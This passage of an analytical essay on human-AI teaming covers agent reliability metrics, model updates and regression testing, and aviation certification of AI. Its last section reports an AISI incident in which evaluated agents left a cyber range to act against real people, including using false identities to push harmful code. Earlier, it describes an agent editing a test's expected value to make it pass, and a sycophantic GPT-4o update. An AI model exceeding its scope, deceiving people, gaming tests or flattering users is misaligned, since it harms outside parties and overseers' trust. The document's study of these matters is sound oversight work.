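METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, offers another way to see what an average hides. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a human expert. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. Its 80 percent horizon is the length at which it would succeed four times in five. To find them, METR fits a curve in which an agent's chance of success at a task of length *t* is

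*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When β is low, success declines gradually, so the gap between the two horizons is wide.

In March 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon, the better-known figure, at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at only about 1 hour 10 minutes. An organisation that can accept failure in one job out of five should therefore give this agent work that takes an expert about an hour. METR has since added a stronger model to its chart, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

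The size of the gap depends partly on the curve used. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve's formula can account for these failures only with a gradual slope. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50 percent horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. The gap would still be more than fourfold. Failures on easy tasks also mean that how hard a human partner finds a task is an imperfect guide to where the agent will fail.

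However, the gap does not measure variation between runs. Agents might succeed half the time at long tasks because each attempt has an even chance of success, or because they can do half the tasks and not the others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks near its 50 percent horizon, which take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

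So GPT-5 was closer to the specialist than its 50 percent average might suggest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its pass^8 on these tasks would be about 33 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for an erratic agent with the same average. The 33 percent is probably somewhat too high, because METR normally runs each task about six times, and an agent with a 90 percent chance of success on a task would pass all six runs more than half the time.

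METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, particularly if reliability is critical and the results are hard to check. METR's benchmark cannot be used to estimate how long such tasks could be. Measuring a 99 percent time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty, and METR has about 230 altogether. An organisation that needs such reliability would have to collect its own evidence.

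### Experiments with a fixed error rate

Psychologists have for decades studied how people work with unreliable machines, usually by holding the machine's error rate constant. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simple simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines for malfunctions. The system detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. Participants with the constant rate missed many more of the malfunctions that the system failed to detect.

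Predictability in a machine partner can have a drawback. Consistent performance seems to have led people to stop checking the machine, even though it kept making mistakes.

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of many experiments on automated diagnostic aids. They estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70 percent of the time is worse than no aid. This rule is useful for a machine that repeatedly makes one kind of judgement. But following it would mean rejecting both of the agents that average 60 percent, and that would be a mistake for a person who knew which tasks the specialist could do.

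Engineers who certify aircraft software or nuclear safety systems also work with a single rate. As Rabanser and colleagues explain, classical reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Calculating it requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands on the system, and limits on its operating conditions. An LLM agent with open-ended work has none of these. For example, when the agent changed the expected total to 10.79, the test passed but the tax charged was wrong, so whether the agent failed depends on how failure is defined.

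The mix of tasks can change the result even when the agent stays the same. When METR (2026) revised its task list in January, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, its estimate of GPT-5's 50 percent horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new list and to chance, and the difference is within the estimates' wide margins of error. A user whose work resembled neither list would have little reason to prefer either figure.

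The classical experiments avoided this problem because the experimenter controlled what the machine had to do. Their findings about people, including the tendency to stop checking, probably carry over to LLM agents. But the experimenter could set the machine's error rate, while an LLM agent's error rate has to be measured separately for each kind of task, with requests worded as people actually word them.

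### People vary too

Human teammates also vary, and teams manage to work with them. METR cites research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks in 0.5 to 1 percent of attempts. It also found that 80 percent of its human testers' attempts took between about a third of the task's estimated true length and three times that length, so a one-hour task might take one tester 20 minutes and another three hours. The attempts came mostly from different people, so this range overstates how much any one colleague varies from day to day.

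This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects an agent only because it doesn't do the same thing every time. Identical behavior was never a requirement in the teaming literature. The drone crews with the software pilot had the most regular coordination, but they handled surprises less well than crews with an experienced human pilot.

The reply is weaker in explaining how people become predictable to each other. If a colleague worked out on Monday that the program was rounding the tax on each item, she will remember and look there first on Tuesday, so her first success makes a second more likely. An LLM agent usually starts each job without any record of the last one, unless a developer has given it notes to read. The developer may learn something about the agent's chances from its success on Monday, but that success doesn't improve them. The developer has to do all of the learning, and some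 of what she has learned may no longer apply once the supplier replaces the model.

Colleagues who are tired or facing a task beyond their ability also often say so or hesitate, and others then check their work more carefully. An agent that gave similar warnings could make up for a good deal of inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by asking agents to rate their confidence after each task. In recent models, the ratings match the success rate much better on average, so tasks rated at 80 percent confidence succeed about 80 percent of the time.

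A developer deciding which results to check needs the agent to report lower confidence on the jobs that went wrong. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help her choose. Newer models' confidence ratings generally distinguish failures from successes better on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models do worse. This is a problem for open-ended work, which resembles GAIA's varied questions more closely than τ-bench's airline service tasks.

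METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions and tools as the agents, but uses the testers' times to estimate how long each task takes an expert. None of these studies compares how much people and agents vary over repeated attempts, so they can't show whether an agent is more variable than a competent employee. This comparison would be hard to run because a person who attempts the same task eight times gets better at it. Researchers could instead give eight employees the same request and compare them with eight runs of an agent. They should also show a partner some of the earlier attempts and ask her to predict which later ones will fail, since an agent that varies more than the employees might still be easier to predict.

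## When the model behind the agent is replaced

A developer who has worked with an agent for some months may know which of its fixes she can accept without reading and which jobs she should do herself. She learned this from working with one version of one model. When the supplier replaces the model, some of what she knows stops being true, and she cannot tell from the chat window which part.

### A better system can make a worse team

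The problem is older than LLM agents. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines teams in which an AI system recommends an answer and a person decides whether to use it. In one experiment, participants judged whether objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective. For each object, they could accept the system's recommendation or work out the answer themselves. The system's mistakes followed a pattern, so people could learn when not to trust it. The researchers then replaced it with a more accurate system. If the new system failed on objects that the old one had handled well, the team could do worse than before, because people kept accepting recommendations about those objects.

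Backward compatibility is a measure of how far a replacement avoids this:

compatibility = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model gets right

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right on 85, but the new one fails on 10 of the 80 that the old one got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 70 | 10 |
| Old model wrong | 15 | 5 |

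Compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5 percent. That is only slightly higher than the roughly 85 percent of old successes that a model with 85 percent accuracy would keep if its mistakes were independent of the old model's.

Suppose a user has learned exactly which 20 of 100 cases the old model gets wrong. She does those herself, correctly, and accepts the other 80 without checking, so all 100 results are right. After the update she works the same way, but the new model gets 10 of those 80 wrong. The team's score falls to 90, although the model's own score has risen from 80 to 85. She also still does all 20 of her own cases, though the new model would have got 15 of them right. If a different replacement had kept all 80 old successes and added five, it would also have scored 85, and the team would still have got all 100 right without her learning anything new.

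The update eventually saves her time overall if she works out the new pattern, but how soon depends on how much time she loses to each mistake that gets through. Suppose she takes five minutes to do a case herself and loses an hour to each such mistake. With the old model, 100 cases took her 100 minutes. The first 100 after the update take 700. Once she knows the new pattern, she does only the 15 cases in every 100 that the new model gets wrong, which takes 75 minutes. She then saves 25 minutes per 100 cases and needs 2,400 cases to make up the 600 minutes she lost on the first 100. If she loses only ten minutes to each mistake, 400 cases are enough.

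Bansal and colleagues also trained and updated systems for three real high-stakes tasks, and found that the usual methods did not produce compatible updates. Their remedy changes what training tries to minimise:

total loss = *L* + λ*D*

*L* is the ordinary loss, which measures how wrong the new model's answers are. *D* is the same loss counted only on cases that the old model got right, and λ sets how heavily to penalize new mistakes on them. A higher λ increases compatibility but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) aims to improve this tradeoff by fitting the penalty to individual users. With a rented LLM, however, only the supplier could train this way, and it cannot know what each customer has stopped checking.

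### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early evidence about language models comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of the two models then behind ChatGPT. The models are long out of date, but the argument over the results is still useful.

One task was to decide whether a number was prime. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 wrote it out in March, averaging 638 characters, but in June it mostly answered just yes or no.

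In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that this was a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The first version of the study had used only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", so neither could really do the task. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers as well, and the figures above come from that revised test. The March model still did much better in it, probably because the composites were easier. Many were even or ended in 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a small factor. The objection therefore holds for hard cases, but the March model did identify easy composites, while the June model's one-word answers got them right only because they were always the same.

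The coding results support the objection more clearly. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only. With the extra text removed, its success rate was 70 percent, up from the earlier version's 52 percent, so the model had become better at coding even though its output no longer suited the system that ran it.

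Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is little comfort to users, whose routines can break either way. How the partner responds to the instruction a team has been using matters more to that team than what it could do under a different one.

The study also separated drift from ordinary variation between runs. In an opinion survey, 27 percent of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When the researchers ran the same version twice, only 2.8 percent of answers changed for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version. On a medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by about four points, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed because the June version corrected some old errors and made new ones.

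### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chen and colleagues compared dated versions that developers could choose between, but people who use a chat product usually cannot choose the version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company changed GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in under a year, all under the same name.

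OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

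The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. A test of whether people like a model tends to favour one that flatters them. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation aimed at sycophancy. It weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and released the model. It didn't announce the change beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle.

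A compatibility score might have missed this as well. For example, a manager might run her plans past the model and notice that it objects to about half of them. When it approves one, she takes that as mild evidence that the plan has no obvious flaw. After the update, it approves nearly everything. Its answers to factual questions may be as accurate as before, but its approval is no longer evidence that a plan is sound, and she will probably think her plans have improved.

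### Changes under an unchanged model

An agent's behaviour can also shift while its model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces poor answers in August and September 2025 to faults in the company's servers. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, but this rose to 16 percent in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

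Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. Two colleagues on the same team could therefore have had quite different results in the same week from what they thought was the same agent. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake.

The next spring brought a different set of causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, lists three changes to the product around the model:

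- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, so that users would wait less. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a feature that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it at every turn thereafter, so the agent lost track of why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep the text between actions to 25 words. One evaluation later showed a 3 percent drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

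Developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected. A Claude Code user could have known the exact model version and still been wrong about how the agent would behave. Anthropic explained the March reduction in a message inside the product, but reports of the other problems were at first hard to tell apart from ordinary complaints, and weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the word limit.

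The model can also change for developers who call it directly, because a supplier can point one API name at successive versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. According to the same paper, none of the drift studies it reviews reports the smallest change its method could detect.

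### How much changes between recent versions

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 public test questions, repeating each question 50 times per model and changing only the model's name. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points between versions and the change was statistically significant. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, the procedure found essentially no changes, so the shares of changed questions reported below are not noise.

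| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
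| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Following instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains both gains and losses. A supplier could have truthfully reported only the 1.9-point improvement in following instructions, and a customer would not have known that the model had become clearly less reliable on one question in twelve.

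The 3.9-point fall in the latest update shrinks to 0.04 points if the scoring allows small departures from the required format. GPT-4's code showed the same pattern three years earlier. A person reading the answers might not notice a decline, but a program that requires an exact format would fail more often.

These shares probably overstate the change in routine work, because Xu and Wu picked tests that the models were neither certain to pass nor certain to fail. They also used single questions, whereas an agent's run has many steps, so a change in the model's behavior may do more damage or the agent may have more chances to recover.

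The effect of replacing a model also depends on how a team words its instructions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document answers a search query. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced 2.5 Flash, the regression rate was 4.8 percent with one established prompting method and 11.5 percent with another.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signs of where new failures would occur in small, openly published models. On a standard set of coding problems, each update broke 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old version had solved. The old version's uncertainty did not reliably predict which cases would break, especially on harder tasks, so a user can't rely on checking only the cases where it was unsure. Measures that compare the two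 versions' internal probabilities gave some further warning, but the best measure depended on the task and the update.

### Models with an expiry date

Organisations often cannot decline an update. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) collects the suppliers' policies. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Google publishes the earliest date it might shut down a model, and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews. OpenAI has set 23 October 2026 as the last day for six models, including GPT-4 and o1. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) comes from a company that sells more than a dozen products built on such models and has had to move to new ones about every 12 months.

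Kim searched public code on GitHub to find when developers switched away from retired models. An estimated 82 percent of these changes came after the shutdown date. Only 40 percent of the late changes were clearly repairs to something in use, so the 82 percent figure should not be read as the share of products that broke. Longer notice seems to help. When OpenAI gave one year's notice before discontinuing a service, 13 percent of developers switched late, compared with 89 percent for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice. But the OpenAI service took more work to replace, which may itself have made developers plan ahead.

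In about 8 percent of genuine migrations, the failure had been silent because the program returned a blank result or a stock reply when the model was missing. One program that identified breeds had answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Only 4.5 percent of the developers' notes mentioned a set of tests that could show what the new model did differently. Commercial teams may be more careful than the owners of public code, many of whom are hobbyists.

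### What happens to a shared mental model

An update affects only part of a team's shared mental model. The developer understands her billing program and the tax rules as well as before, but her knowledge of the agent and how to work with it may be out of date. She may not suspect this, since the agent looks the same.

The better she had adapted to the old model, the less evidence she gets about the new one, which makes her outdated beliefs hard to correct. She has stopped checking 80 kinds of case, so she notices a new mistake in them only when it causes trouble elsewhere. She never sees whether the new model has improved on the other 20, because she does those herself.

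The same goes for training based on accumulated experience. An organisation might teach new staff that the agent handles rounding errors well and asks before it deletes a file. After the next update, those lessons describe a model no longer in use. Experienced colleagues will keep repeating them, and they will be believable because they used to be right. Klein and colleagues relied on teammates having long experience together, but when a model lasts a year, an organisation has to get the benefit of that experience within months.

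Human teams can cope with changes of membership. Cooke's drone crews worked together better with new partners after a break, but they knew that they had a new partner and could pay attention accordingly.

### The case for updating

An organisation that refuses updates keeps its old model's faults, some of them serious. In a test of an agent that looked up facts on Wikipedia, GPT-4's March 2023 version matched the correct answer only 1.2 percent of the time, mostly because it broke the required format. The June version matched it 37.8 percent of the time. In six of the nine rows of Xu and Wu's results, more questions got reliably better than worse. In the study of relevance judgements, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 produced a regression of 6.7 percent with one prompting method, but moving back would have lost 21.8 percent of the newer model's correct judgements. Someone who has adapted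 to the new version would therefore suffer more from going back than she did from the update.

Classical automation also changed over time, so a partner that never changes was an idealisation even in aviation, the field's core domain. Manufacturers have always revised flight software, and not always openly. Boeing gave the 737 MAX an automatic system that could push the nose down, but left it out of the pilots' manuals. The system contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

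Both points are sound, and they show that a policy of never updating would be a mistake. They are a weaker excuse for updating without preparing users. When engineers revise flight software, they can normally list the functions they have changed, so somebody could brief the pilots even if nobody does. Retraining a language model can change its behaviour on tasks that no one had in mind. OpenAI could not have warned users that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic, because it did not yet know. Language models also change faster. In the example with the costly mistakes, a user who handles 100 cases a week and takes one week to notice the change needs another 24 weeks to come out ahead. That is nearly half the life of a model that its supplier replaces every year.

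### What a team can do

Developers can guard against replacement by pinning the version, which means requesting a dated model by its full name instead of using a general name that the supplier can reassign to its newest model. Pinning works only until the version's retirement date. *AI Assurance* (2026) contrasts a pinned model with an ordinary software library, which behaves the same for years once a developer has fixed its version. Anthropic's two reports show that servers and product settings can also change around a pinned model. A team that wants a stable partner therefore has to fix the agent program, its standing instructions and its reasoning setting too. Full control requires running an openly published model on the team's own machines.

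Pinning also lets a team skip versions, and Xu and Wu's figures suggest that this can reduce relearning. In mathematics, a customer who took both updates would have seen 6 percent of questions get reliably worse after the first and 15 percent after the second. Going straight from GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol would have made only 5 percent reliably worse, because many of the changes cancelled out. Skipping a version brought no such benefit in instruction following, where the direct move made 13.3 percent reliably worse, as much as the second update alone.

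Change notes take little effort to write, and OpenAI has promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. But a supplier can report only what it has noticed, and it looks mainly at averages over all its customers. Users may also not adjust even when they are told about a change. Anthropic explained its lower reasoning setting and added several reminders that users could change it, but most kept the new default.

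A team can find out much more by running regression tests, which repeat old tasks on the new version to see what has got worse. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how engineers at the company Tursio do this. They run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite the instructions for those that fail, and repeat until all pass. Then they try the current workload, and if something breaks, they add it to the test set and start again. Their first migration took a couple of months, and this routine cut the time to a couple of weeks.

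One run per task is too few, since success varies between runs of the same version. Xu and Wu cite a study of small open models in which single runs missed 42 percent of the questions whose results had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25 percent of those whose results had not. Teams rarely need 50 runs per task. Running 100 of their own tasks ten times on each version would take 2,000 runs and give a usable picture. They should draw most of the tasks from work that people no longer check, because new mistakes there would go unnoticed. The tasks should also test conduct, such as whether the agent edits a test to make it pass or stops before e-mailing a customer.

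If the old version is still available, a program could send it the cases where the new one looks risky. Sheng and Lu tried this as a proof of concept. This approach requires access to the models' internal probabilities and someone to keep both versions running, so it can ease the transition to the new version but is hardly a substitute for it.

Tests will miss some problems, as the suppliers' own tests did, so users should also be told when the agent has changed. Aircrews and hospital shifts hold a briefing when someone new comes on, and an update calls for one too. Whoever ran the tests would tell users which kinds of work the agent now does better or worse and which of its habits have changed, and would correct the training material the same day. Users also need somewhere to report a sense that something is off, since OpenAI's testers had noticed a problem this way before it appeared in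 the metrics.

For the first weeks, the user should go back to checking a sample of the results she normally accepts. The sample can be small. If one in eight accepted results is now wrong, as in the example, a random 20 will include at least one mistake about 93 percent of the time. She should also hand over a few of the 20 cases she has been doing herself, or she will never find out that the new model can do 15 of them.

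## The limits of the work domain: aviation rules and the 2026 agent tests

After an update, a team can retest its agent on old tasks only if it knows what kinds of task the agent will meet next. The team usually doesn't know this when the agent sets its own tasks. Engineers working on nuclear power stations faced much the same difficulty from the 1960s onwards and developed a method that needs no list of tasks. This method is the best reply to the criticism that classical research on people and machines assumed a closed world.

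### Describing constraints instead of tasks

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen studied accidents in industrial plants and concluded that operators got into the worst trouble in situations the designers had not foreseen. Procedures are little help then, because people can only write them for situations they foresee. Rasmussen therefore developed work domain analysis, which Kim Vicente later set out in his book *Cognitive Work Analysis* (1999). The analysis describes the limits on every possible action in a workplace, whoever takes it. It is harder to follow than a procedure, but it is still useful when something unforeseen happens.

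Analysts usually describe a domain at five levels. Each level is the purpose of the one below it and the means of achieving the one above it. Vicente often used a simulated plant that supplies heated water. The table compares a similar plant with the billing program whose invoice test kept failing.

| Level | Water plant | Billing program |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Deliver water at the rate and temperature that customers need | Charge each customer the right amount |
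| Laws and priorities | Conservation of mass and energy | Tax law and arithmetic |
| General functions | Pumping, storing, heating | Pricing, taxing, invoicing |
| Equipment | Pumps, valves and heaters of limited capacity | Code, tests, databases and permissions |
| Physical form | Where each tank stands | Which machine holds each file |

The second level is the most useful in an emergency. If *V* is the volume of water in a tank, conservation of mass requires that

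rate of change of *V* = inflow − outflow

Suppose 10 litres a minute flow into a tank and 7 flow out through the outlet pipe. The tank should gain 3 litres a minute. If it gains only 1, then either a gauge is wrong or 2 litres a minute are escaping somewhere. The operator can work this out even if no designer anticipated a leak there.

So the classical tradition did prepare for surprises. It expected them to occur inside a domain whose basic constraints would hold whatever happened.

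### What keeps the constraints in place

Most of the constraints in the water plant are physical. An operator can open the wrong valve, but he can't make a pump exceed its capacity or a tank lose water without the water going somewhere.

Rasmussen and his colleagues knew that offices and hospitals are different. Constraints in these workplaces come largely from laws, professional rules and people's intentions, all of which someone can ignore. But other people can usually object. If a doctor prescribes ten times the normal dose, the pharmacist will probably question it.

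In 1997 Rasmussen also described how people at work tend to drift towards the limits of safe practice as they look for ways to save effort and their managers look for ways to save money. He recommended making the limits visible and helping people cope near them. He was thinking of organisations that drift over months or years, slowly enough that someone might notice.

An LLM agent working on the billing program can edit much of what is in the lower rows of the table. The failing test is one of the domain's constraints, and the agent could make it pass by changing the expected total. A physical constraint such as the conservation of mass cannot be edited to stop a leak. Tax law still determines whether the invoice is correct, but it does not prevent the agent from producing a wrong one.

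The edge of the domain is also harder to find for an agent with a command line. Analysts always had to choose where a domain ended, but in a plant they could trace the pipes. The agent can use similar commands to open a file on its own disk or a website on another continent.

Work domain analysis is still possible for an agent, but the result is closer to a specification than to a description of existing constraints, which is what an analyst produces for a power station. Somebody has to put the specified constraints in place with permissions, network rules and separate machines, and then check that they continue to hold.

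### How European aviation draws the line

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which decides whether aircraft and their equipment may fly in the EU, insists that someone draw the boundary before a system enters service. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI:

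| Level | What the AI does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | The AI's output has no link to a decision |
| 1 | Helps a person to perceive, analyse or choose | The person |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically | The AI, under human oversight |
| 3 | Runs operations with little or no human intervention at the time | The AI |

When EASA announced the second issue of its AI concept paper in 2024, it called all of Level 2 "human-AI teaming". The draft third issue is more exact, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of its opening chapters. In *cooperation* (Level 2A), the AI helps a person reach her own goal. In *collaboration* (Level 2B), which is teaming in the strict sense, the person and the AI share a goal and an awareness of the situation, and communicate with each other. The person can override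 the AI at any time and still carries most of the responsibility.

This narrower definition is close to the classical one. The shared goal appears in O'Neill's definition, and the shared awareness appears in the literature on team situation awareness. EASA also requires the developer to provide evidence that the system does its job safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, the conditions in which people will use it. The developer also has to define a more detailed *operational design domain* (ODD) for the AI part alone. The ODD captures the conditions under which the AI part has to work as expected (Werner, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*).

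The ODD of a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, for example, might include daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres, a paved runway with standard markings, and an aircraft on a normal approach between one and six kilometres away. The developer would collect images from across those ranges, train the system on some and test it on others. The aircraft would also need a way to detect dusk or fog, so that the system could warn the pilots or switch itself off.

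EASA needs the ODD because its usual method for conventional software, tracing each line back to a written requirement, does not work for a neural network's learned parameters. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA treats the declared ODD as a "proxy" for this traceability. The agency accepts that no one can check every behaviour of a learning system, and tries to confine the uncertainty to described and tested conditions.

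But an ODD of this kind mainly lists conditions, and has little need to list actions because the equipment already limits them. If the runway camera has no connection to the flight controls, it can only draw an outline on a display. An agent with a command line could meet every stated condition, such as running on the right computer for an authorised user, and still take an action that nobody had considered.

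EASA suggests that an authority ask questions that would expose some of this: where the intended domain ends, what people should not use the system for, and how unexpected behaviour will be detected once the system is in service. The agency also warns that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. For Level 3, its draft proposes that an independent oversight system could replace the human monitor, so a machine would also check the boundary.

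### Generative models at the edge of the rules

EASA's newest texts are cautious about generative models such as LLMs, and none of them is binding yet.

The most advanced is EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI assistance and human-AI teaming, but only for systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning. It leaves generative AI to a later extension. A second proposal will set requirements for applying the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was still moving towards these requirements.

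The draft third issue of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, among other things (EASA, 2026). According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft also brings LLMs into scope. Developers could use ready-made models, but only where a failure would do limited damage and only after careful tests of their performance. The draft covers only AI built for specific jobs in defined contexts. It excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any job, on the grounds that nobody can currently certify it.

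An LLM with a fixed job might therefore fit the scheme. A developer could at least try to write an ODD for a design like COLA, the drone system in which the model can only call functions from a library. The operator's sentences would still be a problem, because ordinary language has no range of values comparable to visibility in kilometres. An agent that chooses its own tasks falls outside the scheme, because its developer could not list everything people should not use it for.

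Another of EASA's suggestions looks more promising for open-ended agents. A tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An engineer could let an LLM draft a maintenance analysis, whatever the model's capabilities, provided she checked all of it before anyone relied on it. This limits how much people rely on the model without restricting what the model can do. It works best when checking is much quicker than doing the job. It also depends on the engineer continuing to check, which people tend to stop doing when a machine is usually right.

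Strict boundaries may keep out systems that would prevent accidents, and the draft makes some allowance for this. If a developer can show that an AI system makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the required level of assurance by one step, though never for functions whose failure would be most catastrophic. A developer could also collect evidence by running the system in the background of real operations without letting it affect them. This widens the domain slowly, but it lets people see what the system does before they depend on it.

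### Nineteen actions outside the range

The boundary was much looser in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a cyber range, a simulated network built for such tests. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an existing one. The assigned work domain was the simulated network.

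In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Seventeen of these came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to persuade the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

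No agent broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from AISI's other systems. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had not told them to leave outside people and systems alone, because earlier models with training in acceptable behaviour had not seemed to need the instruction. AISI intended the agents to stay within the simulated network, but its software let them reach most of the internet. It relied on the models to stay within the intended boundary without being told, as Miller's football captain relies on his team not to shoot the opposing players.

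In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also contributed by leading the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its assigned scope. AISI thinks models are more likely to break rules when a task is nearly impossible. But it also found that in some runs the agent left the range even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving a research system. The behaviour had begun on 25 July. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of learning about it.

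The discovery resembles the leaking tank in that more was flowing out than the work could explain. A plant operator can rely on conservation of mass, but somebody at AISI had to install the monitoring and decide what normal traffic looked like. The monitoring was for general security, and nobody had designed it to watch this evaluation. Approval prompts like those coding agents use would have needed a person to answer them throughout 122 runs.

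AISI now plans to require staff to justify internet access each time, to restrict that access more finely, and to monitor evaluations as they run so that it can block actions outside their scope. It also intends to check that tasks can be solved by the intended route. The principle is that containment should not depend on what the model does. EASA applies much the same principle to the runway camera, though the camera's wiring already provides a good part of the containment.

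Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 percent, but this does not measure how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattack misuse, a configuration that is not commercially available, and the task itself called for hacking. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people and when they thought everything was part of the test. The figure is doubtful even as a rate for these tests, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity and some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

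### Agents that were supposed to be alone

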